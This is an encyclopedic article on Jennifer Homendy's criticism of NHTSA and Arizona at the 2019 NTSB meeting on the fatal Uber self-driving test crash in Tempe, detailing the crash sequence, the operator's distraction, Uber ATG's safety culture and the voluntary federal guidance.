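# Jennifer Homendy's statements at the 2019 NTSB meeting on the fatal Uber self-driving crash

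## The crash in Tempe and the meeting that judged it

In March 2018, a self-driving car that the ride-hailing company Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian named Elaine Herzberg. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US federal agency that investigates accidents, held a public meeting on 19 November 2019 to decide why the crash had happened. Jennifer Homendy, one of the Board's three members at the time, said that the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had "put technology advancement here before saving lives", as Tom Krisher of the Associated Press reported. She also faulted Arizona for failing to regulate the testing of self-driving cars.

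Homendy's statements mattered because, as a board member, she had a vote on the official explanation of the crash, and the NTSB's job includes telling other parts of government what they have got wrong. She had no power to make NHTSA act.

### The NTSB, NHTSA and Homendy

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the US Department of Transportation and moved it out in 1974. Homendy (2019) explained why in *Testimony before the Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure*, seven months before the Tempe meeting. She said that the department regulates the transport system and an accident may expose faults in that system, so Congress wanted investigators who were "totally separate and independent". The president appoints the Board's members with the Senate's consent. The Board has five seats, according to slides by the NTSB's Kristin Poland (2022), who was also at the Tempe meeting.

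The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It selects road accidents to investigate in cooperation with the state concerned. It then determines a probable cause, which is its formal statement of why the accident happened, and recommends changes to those who could make them. It does not write operating standards, certify anyone or assign blame, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages. It relies on persuasion, which has worked fairly well. By Homendy's count in 2019, the agency had issued more than 14,650 recommendations, and the recipients had carried out over 82 percent of them.

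NHTSA, part of the Department of Transportation, sets and enforces vehicle safety standards. The NTSB cannot, so if it wants a rule for test cars, it has to ask NHTSA or a state to write one. It did so after the Tempe meeting, sending its recommendations to NHTSA's acting administrator, James Owens, on 11 December and asking for a response within 90 days (NTSB, 2019).

Homendy had joined the Board in August 2018, five months after the crash, on President Donald Trump's nomination. She had worked since 2004 for the House of Representatives subcommittee on railroads, pipelines and hazardous materials, where she was a staff director, and before that had represented the Teamsters union in Washington. Her background was in transport legislation rather than cars or software. Robert Sumwalt was chairman of the NTSB in 2019, and Homendy became chair in August 2021, as Insurance Journal reported in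 *‘Be Honest’* (2021).

### The crash, second by second

The crash happened at 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, on North Mill Avenue, a dry and lit road with a 45 mph limit. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG) had added an automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that do all the driving on a given route. The system was developmental, meaning it was still being tested. A vehicle operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. She was on her second lap of an 11.2-mile loop, and the ADS had been driving for about 19 minutes. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road 380 feet south of the nearest crosswalk.

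The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which the Board adopted at the meeting. It relies largely on data supplied by Uber ATG. Investigators compared Uber ATG's data on the car's movements with data from Volvo's control modules and found the two consistent, but they had no second source for how the ADS detected and classified Herzberg.

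The ADS detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. It then labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or, if it could not identify the object, "other". The software used the label to presume a goal for the object. For example, it presumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's tracking history, which recorded where it had already detected the object. The software gave no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary.

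Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. This rule, which investigators also describe in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, did much of the damage. A single position does not reveal which way somebody is walking, or whether she is walking at all, and each new label took the software back to a single position. The labels changed often:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
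|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

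Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS predicted each time that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path. Lost history was only part of the problem, because the wrong label led to bad predictions even when it was stable. At 3.9 seconds, the label had held long enough for the ADS to use some history, but it still predicted that she would travel up the neighbouring lane because it had labelled her a vehicle.

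Classifying Herzberg correctly might have helped. If the software kept classifying an object as a pedestrian, it could use the object's observed speed and direction to predict a crossing away from a crosswalk. But it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributed this to her not being at a crosswalk and to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers. The lack of any allowance for jaywalkers became the headline when Fortune (2019) covered the evidence. These two statements about the design are a little hard to reconcile. Apparently the software could handle a pedestrian in the middle of a block, but in this case had no way to recognize one.

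At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS planned to steer around the unknown object on the right. Three tenths of a second later, Herzberg was fully in the car's path and the plan was no longer possible. The system recognised only at that point that a collision was imminent.

The system then behaved as Uber ATG had designed it to. The company had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, and had also limited how abruptly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision required exceeding these limits, the software treated the situation as an emergency and held off braking for one second, a pause the NTSB calls action suppression. Uber ATG told investigators it was worried that false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over, but no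 alert sounded to prompt her.

After the pause, the car would brake up to the limits if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually. The system was designed not to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

When the pause began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. Even if full braking at 7 metres per second squared had begun immediately, the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop. The ADS therefore probably could not have stopped in time, although hard braking would have slowed the car. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking did not intervene because Uber ATG had arranged for it to switch off whenever the ADS was driving.

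The pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the alert sounded. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash, began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Investigators could not tell whether the gradual slowdown had started when she took the wheel. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. It had been doing nearly 45 mph four seconds earlier, but it slowed mostly because the ADS was preparing for a right turn at the next junction, not reacting to Herzberg.

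### The meeting of 19 November 2019

Two weeks before the meeting, the NTSB released more than 400 pages of evidence but left the cause for the Board to determine. In its legal notice, *Sunshine Act Meeting* (2019), the NTSB scheduled the Tempe report for 1:30 p.m. at its conference centre in Washington, after a morning session on an engine failure aboard a Southwest Airlines jet. Both sessions were open to the public.

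At the board meeting, NTSB staff presented a draft report, the members questioned them, and the members voted. Some reporters called the meeting a hearing, as AFP did in *Uber safety culture lacking in autonomous car incident* (2019), but it had no sworn witnesses or opposing sides. The names of three members appear at the end of the report: Sumwalt, Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg and Homendy. Sumwalt opened the meeting by calling the actions of both the automated driving system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", as IndustryWeek reported in *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

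The formal parties to the investigation were two Volvo companies, Uber ATG and the Arizona Department of Transportation, but not NHTSA. Homendy put her questions about federal policy to the NTSB's own staff, and NHTSA responded in a press statement.

The Board adopted the findings, probable cause and recommendations without amendment, according to *NTSB Shares Investigation Findings and Recommendations Regarding March 2018 Uber ATG Fatality* (2019), a note by the law firm Eckert Seamans the day after the meeting. Homendy's remarks at the meeting were her own comments on the adopted text, and the Board did not vote on them.

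The probable cause has an order. The NTSB put first the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It then named three contributing failures at Uber ATG:

1. inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks;
2. ineffective oversight of vehicle operators;
3. a lack of adequate ways to deal with automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a person monitors a machine that nearly always works.

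The Board attributed all of these to Uber ATG's inadequate safety culture, meaning that the unit's decisions, staffing and habits gave safety too little priority. It listed two further factors last, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing. Electrek (2019) got the order wrong by calling safety culture the leading probable cause.

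The Board did not mention NHTSA, the federal regulator, in the probable cause, though Homendy's remarks alone could easily suggest that it had blamed the agency for the crash. The Board criticized NHTSA in its 19 findings, two of which concern the agency's handling of developers' safety reports. It also issued six recommendations: two to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to Uber ATG, and one to the association that represents state motor vehicle officials.

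### The record of Homendy's words

The NTSB offered the public live and archived webcasts of the meeting. Such archives could be short-lived. MyCarDoesWhat's notice for an earlier NTSB event, *Expert Panel and Roundtable on Oct. 27*, gives an archive period of three months. Homendy's remarks are preserved in press reports, and Landsberg mentions her once in a written statement.

The press reports agree well on the main points. Krisher, The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019) and The Nation Thailand's *U.S. oversight of self-driving cars falls short* (2019) all quote the remark about technology and saving lives, and their wording differs only by a plural and one substantive phrase. In Krisher's version the sentence begins "In my opinion", which makes the accusation plainly a personal judgement. The other two omit those words, so the accusation could be read as the Board's.

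Homendy's joke that NHTSA's guidance, "A Vision for Safety", should be called "A Vision for Lax Safety" is also well documented. The Truth About Cars and The Nation Thailand both reported it, as did Patrick McGee of the Financial Times, who was tweeting from the meeting. It is less clear what she was calling "laughable". In The Truth About Cars, the word directly follows the joke about the title, but The Nation Thailand applies it to an approach that relies on companies to volunteer safety information.

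McGee made a more serious error in tweets that Electrek reprinted, identifying Kristin Poland as an NHTSA official when she worked for the NTSB. Homendy had asked whether federal policy had adequate safeguards, and Poland answered no. The error makes her answer read like an admission by the regulator, but she was an NTSB investigator agreeing with a member of her own Board. Her answer is still meaningful, but much less so than an admission from NHTSA would have been.

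Landsberg filed a concurring opinion six days after the meeting, which the NTSB printed with its report. He wrote that Homendy had read aloud NHTSA's mission statement, which opens with a promise to "save lives, prevent injuries". He quoted none of her sharper phrases, but he himself urged NHTSA to "put safety first and technology advancement second", which is very close to what she had said.

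## What the Board found about the operator and about Uber

The Board accepted much of two explanations for Herzberg's death. One is that Uber ATG paid a trained operator to watch the road and she looked at a phone instead. The other is that the company gave one person a job that people do badly, removed much of what might have made up for her lapses, and rarely checked how she was doing. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that lawyers put both versions to an Arizona court that year. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, said the operator had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. The defence lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, said it was "not a question of if but when" once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

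### The operator's glances

Rafaela Vasquez, who was 44, had worked for Uber ATG since June 2017. Her three-week training covered the limits of the ADS and how to handle jaywalking pedestrians. She had since completed the Tempe loop 73 times with the ADS driving. The company's rules banned phone use at the wheel. It had never disciplined her, and it gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

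NTSB investigators timed the operator's glances on video from a camera facing the driver's seat. The car was on public roads for 39 minutes and moving for 31.5 of them. She spent 34 percent of that moving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the stretch of North Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg. The final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted about five.

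A car at 45 mph travels about 330 feet during a five-second glance. Herzberg was about 350 feet away when the radar first detected her, so Vasquez was looking down for nearly the whole distance in which she could have seen Herzberg and reacted.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had roughly two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin braking in time to stop, depending on when she came into view. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same Volvo towards the site could see a colleague, dressed in dark clothes and holding a bicycle, from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, which made the colleague easier to spot. The NTSB's own estimate was more cautious, allowing that a driver coming out of the bend before the crash site might not have noticed Herzberg until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before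 impact. Braking as hard as the road allowed would have stopped the car in 2.1 seconds.

The lower figure probably slightly understates the time the hypothetical driver would have had to react. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the braking time from the time to impact, but a braking car covers less ground than one at constant speed in the same time. At the measured braking rate, the Volvo would have stopped in about 70 feet, which leaves about 2.7 seconds to react from the start of the straight.

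It is less certain what Vasquez was looking at. The bottom of the console was outside the camera's view, but the camera had recorded her putting a phone there before the drive. Her streaming account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to Uber ATG's tablet, but the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Her lawyers later said that she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If they were right, her employer's messages had distracted her, which would shift some of the blame to Uber, though she still wasn't watching the road.

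### Automation complacency

The Board called Vasquez's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It cited evidence of complacency from several fields, including an experiment on simulated industrial monitoring by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), work on air traffic controllers by Metzger and Parasuraman (2001), and its own investigation of a passenger ship that ran aground near Nantucket in 1995.

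Citing *The Psychology of Vigilance* by Davies and Parasuraman (1982), the NTSB explains that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Uber ATG's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Each uneventful lap gives the operator more reason to think that looking away is harmless. Improving the software can therefore make the operator less watchful while the software still needs watching.

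About 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took the wheel three seconds later. In the emergency, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Even if it had sounded when the ADS recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it would probably have been too late for a driver who needed three seconds, so Uber ATG's design depended on her already watching the road.

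One reasonable objection to the word "complacency" is that it blames a person for a normal human limit. The NTSB quotes a NASA report by Prinzel (2002) that describes complacency as "self-satisfaction" based on an "unjustified assumption" that the system is working. Somebody whose attention drifts after 73 safe trips need not be self-satisfied. The NTSB also gives a more neutral definition, insufficient attention that typically results from a low failure rate. It also writes that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation, which supports the objection.

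The website Visual Expert similarly argues that the NTSB's probable cause blamed Vasquez and ignored the agency's own discussion of complacency. This is only partly fair, because the Board put her failure first but also listed Uber ATG's failure to deal with complacency as a contributing factor. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anybody in Vasquez's position could reasonably respond instantly. By the NTSB's estimate, she would not have needed to if she had already been watching. The difficult part was to keep watching through repeated laps when almost nothing happened.

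Still, complacency is a better explanation for a wandering mind than for a decision to play a television show. The show was playing about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so the operator had not yet had time to be lulled by the ADS that evening. The NTSB described her 26.5-second glance as deliberate. Vice Chairman Landsberg, in his concurring statement, asked why anyone would do this and pointed to the 73 successful trips. He may well be right that she had learned from them that she could get away with it, which makes her choice easier to understand, though it was still a choice.

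### The job Uber ATG designed

Uber ATG employed more than 1,000 people, including 254 vehicle operators in Tempe, but it had no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no manager solely responsible for assessing the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations had that duty in addition to their own job and had no experience in safety management. The staff did have a list of company values, including "Sometimes we fail, but failure makes us smarter", according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*.

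Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried one person in the driver's seat to watch the road and another alongside to record the software's behaviour on a laptop. Uber ATG moved to a single operator during September and October 2017, and Vasquez switched to working alone on 25 October. The change came about five months before the crash, although *The world's first robot car death was the result of human error* (Hawkins, 2019) put it "in the weeks before the crash".

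Uber ATG told investigators that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB accepted that the tablet made the task simpler but thought these benefits did not justify removing the second operator. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and nobody else was there to spot a hazard or remind her of her duties. A second operator would presumably also have noticed that she was watching a television show.

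Uber could have checked on its operators through the cameras facing them, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. They usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation, and the person best placed to report one was the second operator, whom Uber had removed. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber ATG used the cameras to identify 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy called for dismissal. This is probably the most damaging evidence against the company, because these violations gave it good reason to expect phone use and look for it, even without knowing the research on vigilance.

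The company was lax about other rules too. It required drug tests before employment and after crashes, but Vasquez never took one, even though her supervisor came to the scene. The Board found no sign that she was impaired. It treated the missing tests as evidence of a poor safety culture, not as a cause of the crash.

A former Uber ATG employee told Hawkins that Vasquez "had one chance to save her life", while Uber "had dozens". Hawkins also reported that the unit was under pressure to show results to a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who was reportedly considering closing it. The Board made no finding about that pressure. In Hawkins's article, Mary "Missy" Cummings, then director of a Duke University laboratory on humans and autonomy, said companies should treat safety drivers as partners whose observations can improve the tests, but that she knew of none that did and that doing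 so would cost money.

### Switching off Volvo's brakes

The Volvo came with a system called City Safety, which could warn a driver about a pedestrian ahead and brake if the driver did nothing. Volvo had made it possible for Uber ATG to switch this system off. The two companies explained that City Safety's radar and Uber ATG's radar used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and that the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's command if both tried to brake.

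Volvo later simulated the crash with City Safety working. Because Herzberg's exact movements were uncertain, it ran 20 versions with different walking speeds and crossing angles. City Safety warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 versions the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph, not the actual 39 mph.

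These results need some caution because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that its sensors worked ideally. The pedestrian function was also rated only up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster when the simulated braking began. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed track with the same model at the same speed, using a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB's conclusion that City Safety might have prevented the crash or made it less severe seems about right.

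The Board faulted Uber ATG for switching off City Safety without replacing everything the system could do, but it did not say that the company should never have switched it off. Uber ATG's own software, which capped braking, could do less than City Safety. By the time the company resumed testing, nine months after the crash, it had resolved the conflict between the two systems by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system should have priority.

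### How the Board joined the two explanations

The Board's findings attribute Vasquez's extended distraction partly to Uber ATG's safety culture and the poor oversight that came with it. Chairman Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* (2019). On this view, Vasquez's failure came last but was not necessarily the largest. But the NTSB's statement of probable cause lists it first, and the NTSB does not explain how it ranks causes.

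News coverage gave people different impressions of who was at fault. Hawkins's headline blamed human error, while ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* (2019) reported that most of the blame had gone to Uber.

Landsberg applied the idea of complacency to the company more than his colleagues did. He said at the meeting that the term "needs to be in everyone's vocabulary", and in his written statement he used it for the decision to remove the second operator. He argued that Uber ATG decided it could do without a dedicated observer because testing was going well. The company attributed the decision to the tablet and the larger fleet, but the two accounts are compatible, since managers can also become less careful after a long run without serious trouble.

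### What Uber ATG changed

Uber ATG stopped all road testing the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters.

| | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Checks on attention | Recorded video, rarely reviewed | A chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and a report to the supervisor |
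| Volvo's automatic braking | Off while the ADS drove | On |
| ADS response to an emergency | One-second pause, with no hard braking just to soften a crash | Immediate braking, even if only to soften a crash |
| Time in the driver's seat | Up to 10 hours | Up to 4 hours per shift |
| Safety staff | No separate department | A department independent of development and testing |

The company also changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and to account for jaywalkers. It then simulated the Tempe crash with the newer software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since Uber ATG was testing its fixes on the crash that prompted them.

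The Board's only recommendation to Uber ATG was to finish putting in place a safety management system, a formal programme for setting safety policy, managing risks, checking that the controls work, and training staff. The company expected to finish by 2024. In its findings, the Board said only that the reforms so far "begin to address" the problems.

Sumwalt was warmer in person. He praised Uber for cooperating and said that its chief executive "did not hang up on me", a dig at Tesla's Elon Musk, who had ended a call with him during another investigation. He also used Uber's reforms to challenge its competitors. Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls Uber's Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing* quotes him as saying, "Uber is now working on a safety management system. Are you?" He added that they did not need to have a crash first.

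### Homendy's view of inattention

Homendy voted for these findings along with Sumwalt and Landsberg, but Landsberg made the memorable remarks about complacency and Sumwalt made those about safety culture. Press accounts of the meeting quote Homendy on regulators and standards, not on Vasquez's attention or Uber ATG's culture.

She spoke about inattention much more directly on 31 March 2026, when, as chair, she opened a meeting on two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. The system steers and controls speed hands-free but still requires the driver to watch the road. In her *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, she said that she often uses adaptive cruise control in her Subaru but avoids its lane-centring feature because "I will get distracted". She said that decades of research had found humans "poorly suited" to monitoring automation, and cited a 2001 study of air traffic controllers,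 apparently the one the NTSB had cited in the Tempe report.

Homendy also described a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that drivers learn the pattern of a car's attention safeguards and do other things in between. This finding is a reason to doubt that a chime like Uber ATG's would be enough by itself.

She did not mention Tempe, and the Ford drivers were ordinary motorists, not paid test operators. But she expects to become distracted herself, so she probably doesn't think hiring better operators would be enough.

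### The criminal case

In March 2019, eight months before the Board met, an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", The Nation Thailand reported. Tempe police recommended a manslaughter charge against Vasquez. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, and she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, according to *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (Shepardson, 2023).

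The operator's lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber should share the blame. Judge David Garbarino accepted the plea agreement and sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could reduce her felony conviction to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

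## Homendy's case against the federal government and Arizona

At the November 2019 meeting, Homendy's main complaint was that governments had let Uber ATG and its competitors test on public roads without showing that they were doing so safely. She blamed NHTSA most, arguing that the agency exists to save lives but had only advised developers, and so had "put technology advancement here before saving lives". She separately blamed Arizona for failing to regulate. Reporters quoted her in fragments and did not always give the order, but the fragments form one argument.

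### From NHTSA's mission to her accusation

Homendy's argument starts from NHTSA's mission statement, which she read aloud. The statement promises to save lives and then lists the means, which the NTSB's report gives as "education, research, safety standards and enforcement activity". The list supports her argument as much as the promise does, because NHTSA had published guidance on automated driving but no safety standard, which left little to enforce. The agency could still act against a defective vehicle, but usually only after something had gone wrong.

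Homendy then said, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*, "I wrote laws for over 14 years," and that there was "a big difference" between "should" or "encourage" and "shall". The figure matches her time on the staff of a House subcommittee, from 2004 to 2018. In a law, "shall" creates a duty and "should" does not, so a developer that ignored NHTSA's guidance broke no rule. Hawkins quotes her making the point more bluntly. She said the agency might as well tell companies that it would like their assessments but wasn't really requiring them, and asked, "So why do it?"

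Homendy then said, "There's no requirement. There's no evaluation. There's no real standards issued," as quoted in AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash* (2019), a copy of the Associated Press report. The NTSB's report supports all of these claims.

The accusation that NHTSA put technology before lives is an inference from these claims, and it is less certain than they are. The missing requirement, evaluation and standards could mean that the agency cares more about technology than safety, or that it thinks the technology will save more lives if rules don't slow it down. AZPM describes NHTSA's reasoning in the second way.

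Homendy directed her remark about technology only at NHTSA. FreightWaves quotes her blaming both the federal government and Arizona for "a major failing" in not regulating these operations. The Nation Thailand ends the same quotation after the federal government, so it omits her criticism of Arizona.

### Differences in the quotations

The Nation Thailand's article is a syndicated Washington Post report. Another copy, Laris's *NTSB*, joins "should" and "encourage" as "should encourage", which doesn't change Homendy's point.

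Reports of Homendy's joke about the title of NHTSA's guidance vary more. Hawkins, writing in The Verge, says she renamed it "A Vision for Lack of Safety". The other reporters who repeated the joke wrote "lax safety", and Hawkins says elsewhere in his article that she called the guidance "lax". She almost certainly said "lax", and the other version may have arisen because "lax" sounds the same as "lacks". *NTSB finds inadequate safeguards in place for self driving vehicle testing*, published by NACTO, an association of city transport officials, attributes "laughably lax" to an unnamed Board member. That phrase looks like two of Homendy's words joined together.

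Kristin Poland, who answered "No" to Homendy's question about federal safeguards, was deputy director of the NTSB's Office of Highway Safety, according to The Truth About Cars. By that account, the tweet that Electrek reprinted was wrong to call her an NHTSA official.

### The guidance she attacked

The NTSB's report describes the three policy documents on automated vehicles that NHTSA had issued by the time of the meeting. The first, issued in September 2016, gave basic guidance on testing and deployment. It also set out a plan to ask developers for safety self-assessment reports describing their approach to safety. NHTSA expected the reports to be voluntary but said it might make them mandatory later.

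The second document, published in September 2017, was "Automated Driving Systems 2.0: A Vision for Safety", whose title Homendy mocked. It listed 12 areas for developers to consider, including how the system detects and responds to objects, interacts with people, and records data. NHTSA gave little specific advice on meeting the goals in each area and no method for checking whether a developer had met them. Developers did not have to follow the guidance or file a report, and NHTSA stated that any reports they filed would not need its approval.

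The third document, in October 2018, brought in other agencies of the Department of Transportation but kept the reports voluntary and unassessed. NHTSA had therefore already replaced the title Homendy joked about, but the arrangement she objected to was still in place. That arrangement was the work of both parties. The first document came out under President Barack Obama and the other two under Trump, who had nominated her.

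The guidance on monitoring drivers looks especially weak after the Tempe crash. NHTSA said that developers "are encouraged to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor a driver's engagement. A developer could follow this advice by considering monitoring and deciding against it. Uber ATG arguably went beyond this advice by putting cameras in its cars, but supervisors rarely looked at the video.

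NHTSA had also said that the self-assessment reports were meant to show the public that developers were considering safety, and to build "public trust, acceptance, and confidence". That is a reasonable aim, but a company trying to win the public's trust has little reason to dwell on its weaknesses.

The Volvo met every federal standard that applied to it, even after Uber ATG installed its own system and switched off Volvo's automatic braking. NHTSA did not require automatic braking on any car and had set no minimum performance for an ADS. Homendy's phrase "no real standards" is fair as a description of automated driving, but not of the car as a whole.

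The NTSB had already objected to this policy in December 2018, in comments to the Department of Transportation. It wrote that manufacturers' road testing of new technology "cannot serve to demonstrate safety" and asked for an approach that defined safety before road testing began.

### Sixteen reports and 62 permits

The staff's main evidence that voluntary reporting had failed was that 16 manufacturers and developers had filed a self-assessment report with NHTSA, while 62 had permits to test in California with an operator in the car.

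The 16 filers and the 62 California permit holders come from different lists, so 16 out of 62 is not exactly the share of Californian testers that had reported. The filers could have been testing anywhere in the country, or not testing at all, and the permit count is from January 2019, some months before the count of reports. The ratio is an upper limit on that share, because even if all 16 filers were among the 62, about three quarters of the permit holders had filed nothing.

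The comparison shows that NHTSA could not rely on voluntary reports to learn what was happening on public roads, which is enough to support Homendy's point about "shall". It does not show that companies without a report were more dangerous. Uber ATG filed its own report in November 2018, more than seven months after Herzberg's death and about seven weeks before it resumed road testing.

Ensar Becic, the NTSB's project manager for the investigation, told the Board that some of the reports had a good amount of detail while others "frankly, read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars. Hawkins reported this as "many" of the 16, which is more than Becic said. The NTSB's report says only that the reports vary considerably in detail and in the topics they discuss.

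AZPM reports that staff told the Board NHTSA had no mechanism for assessing developers' self-assessment reports. Pennsylvania's experience suggests that assessing them would do some good. After the Tempe crash, the state's transportation department began to review developers' testing plans, and six companies applied. None received a permit immediately, because the department asked each for more documents or a clearer explanation. Pennsylvania also accepted the federal self-assessment in place of its own risk plan, and two developers used that option, so the state was relying on a document that NHTSA had asked for but had not assessed.

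A mandatory report might have helped prevent the Tempe crash, because Uber ATG had no formal safety plan in March 2018 and would have had to write something. But a company could truthfully report that it had cameras facing its operators without mentioning that nobody watched the recordings, and an evaluator would have had to ask to find that out.

### Arizona's rules

Homendy's charge that Arizona had failed to regulate is well supported. When Uber ATG began testing there, the state's rules came from an executive order that Governor Doug Ducey issued in August 2015. It allowed automated vehicles on public roads with or without a person inside. The only condition on operating the system was that someone, in the car or elsewhere, direct the vehicle's movement if necessary. The order did not oblige the Arizona Department of Transportation to require companies to apply before testing.

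Ducey issued a new order on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. Companies testing without anyone in the car now had to state in writing that:

- the vehicle met federal safety standards or had an exemption;
- it could bring itself to a reasonably safe state if its system failed;
- it met the rules on registration, licensing and insurance.

The statement was due within 60 days of the start of testing, and the department had no process for checking whether it was true. Companies that tested with a person in the car had to follow existing law but did not have to submit anything. Uber ATG always had an operator in the car, so it never filed a statement or an application.

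The Tempe crash is good evidence that a person in the driver's seat is not enough of a safeguard alone, although the order made the natural assumption that she would be.

Eight days after the crash, Ducey had the department suspend Uber ATG's testing. In October 2018 he ordered the creation of an institute to research automated vehicles and help develop policy. But when the NTSB met 20 months after the crash, other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber ATG had. In finding 18, the Board criticised both the state's lack of a safety-focused approval process at the time of the crash and its "inaction in developing such a process ...".

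Homendy also criticized other states. "We have 29 states that have — but not really," she said of safety standards, according to Transport Topics, adding that some of those states had not issued robust ones. Her number matches the NTSB's report, which lists 29 states with some policy related to automated driving and 21 with no regulations on testing as of June 2019. The 29 include Arizona, which supports her qualification. By the time the report was published, 40 states had some kind of policy, though many of those policies did not concern testing.

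Some states did more. California required a permit, with conditions that included operator training and earlier tests in controlled settings. Mind Matters (2019) therefore exaggerates in saying that no state demanded even minimal evidence beyond what companies volunteered.

Stricter rules can also have bad effects. California requires companies to report how often their systems disengage. The NTSB cites a warning by Koopman and Osyk (2019) that a developer could improve its figures by letting the system keep driving in riskier situations. The NTSB also said that no comprehensive study had measured how well the state rules worked. Homendy's case that states had done too little is therefore better supported than any claim about which rules they should have written.

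### What the Board adopted

Much of Homendy's criticism has a counterpart in the text that she and her colleagues approved:

| Homendy's charge | The Board's text |
|---|---|
| No requirement to report | Finding 17 says that mandatory reports, with NHTSA evaluating them, would give "a uniform, minimal level of assessment". Recommendation H-19-47 asks NHTSA to require them. |
| No evaluation | Finding 19 calls NHTSA's self-assessment process "inadequate". H-19-48 asks for ongoing evaluation, including whether developers monitor their operators adequately. |
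| No real standards | Finding 19 notes the lack of federal safety standards. No recommendation asks NHTSA to write them. |
| Technology before lives | No counterpart |
| Arizona failed to regulate | Finding 18 and the probable cause criticise the state's oversight. H-19-49 and H-19-50 ask it to change. |

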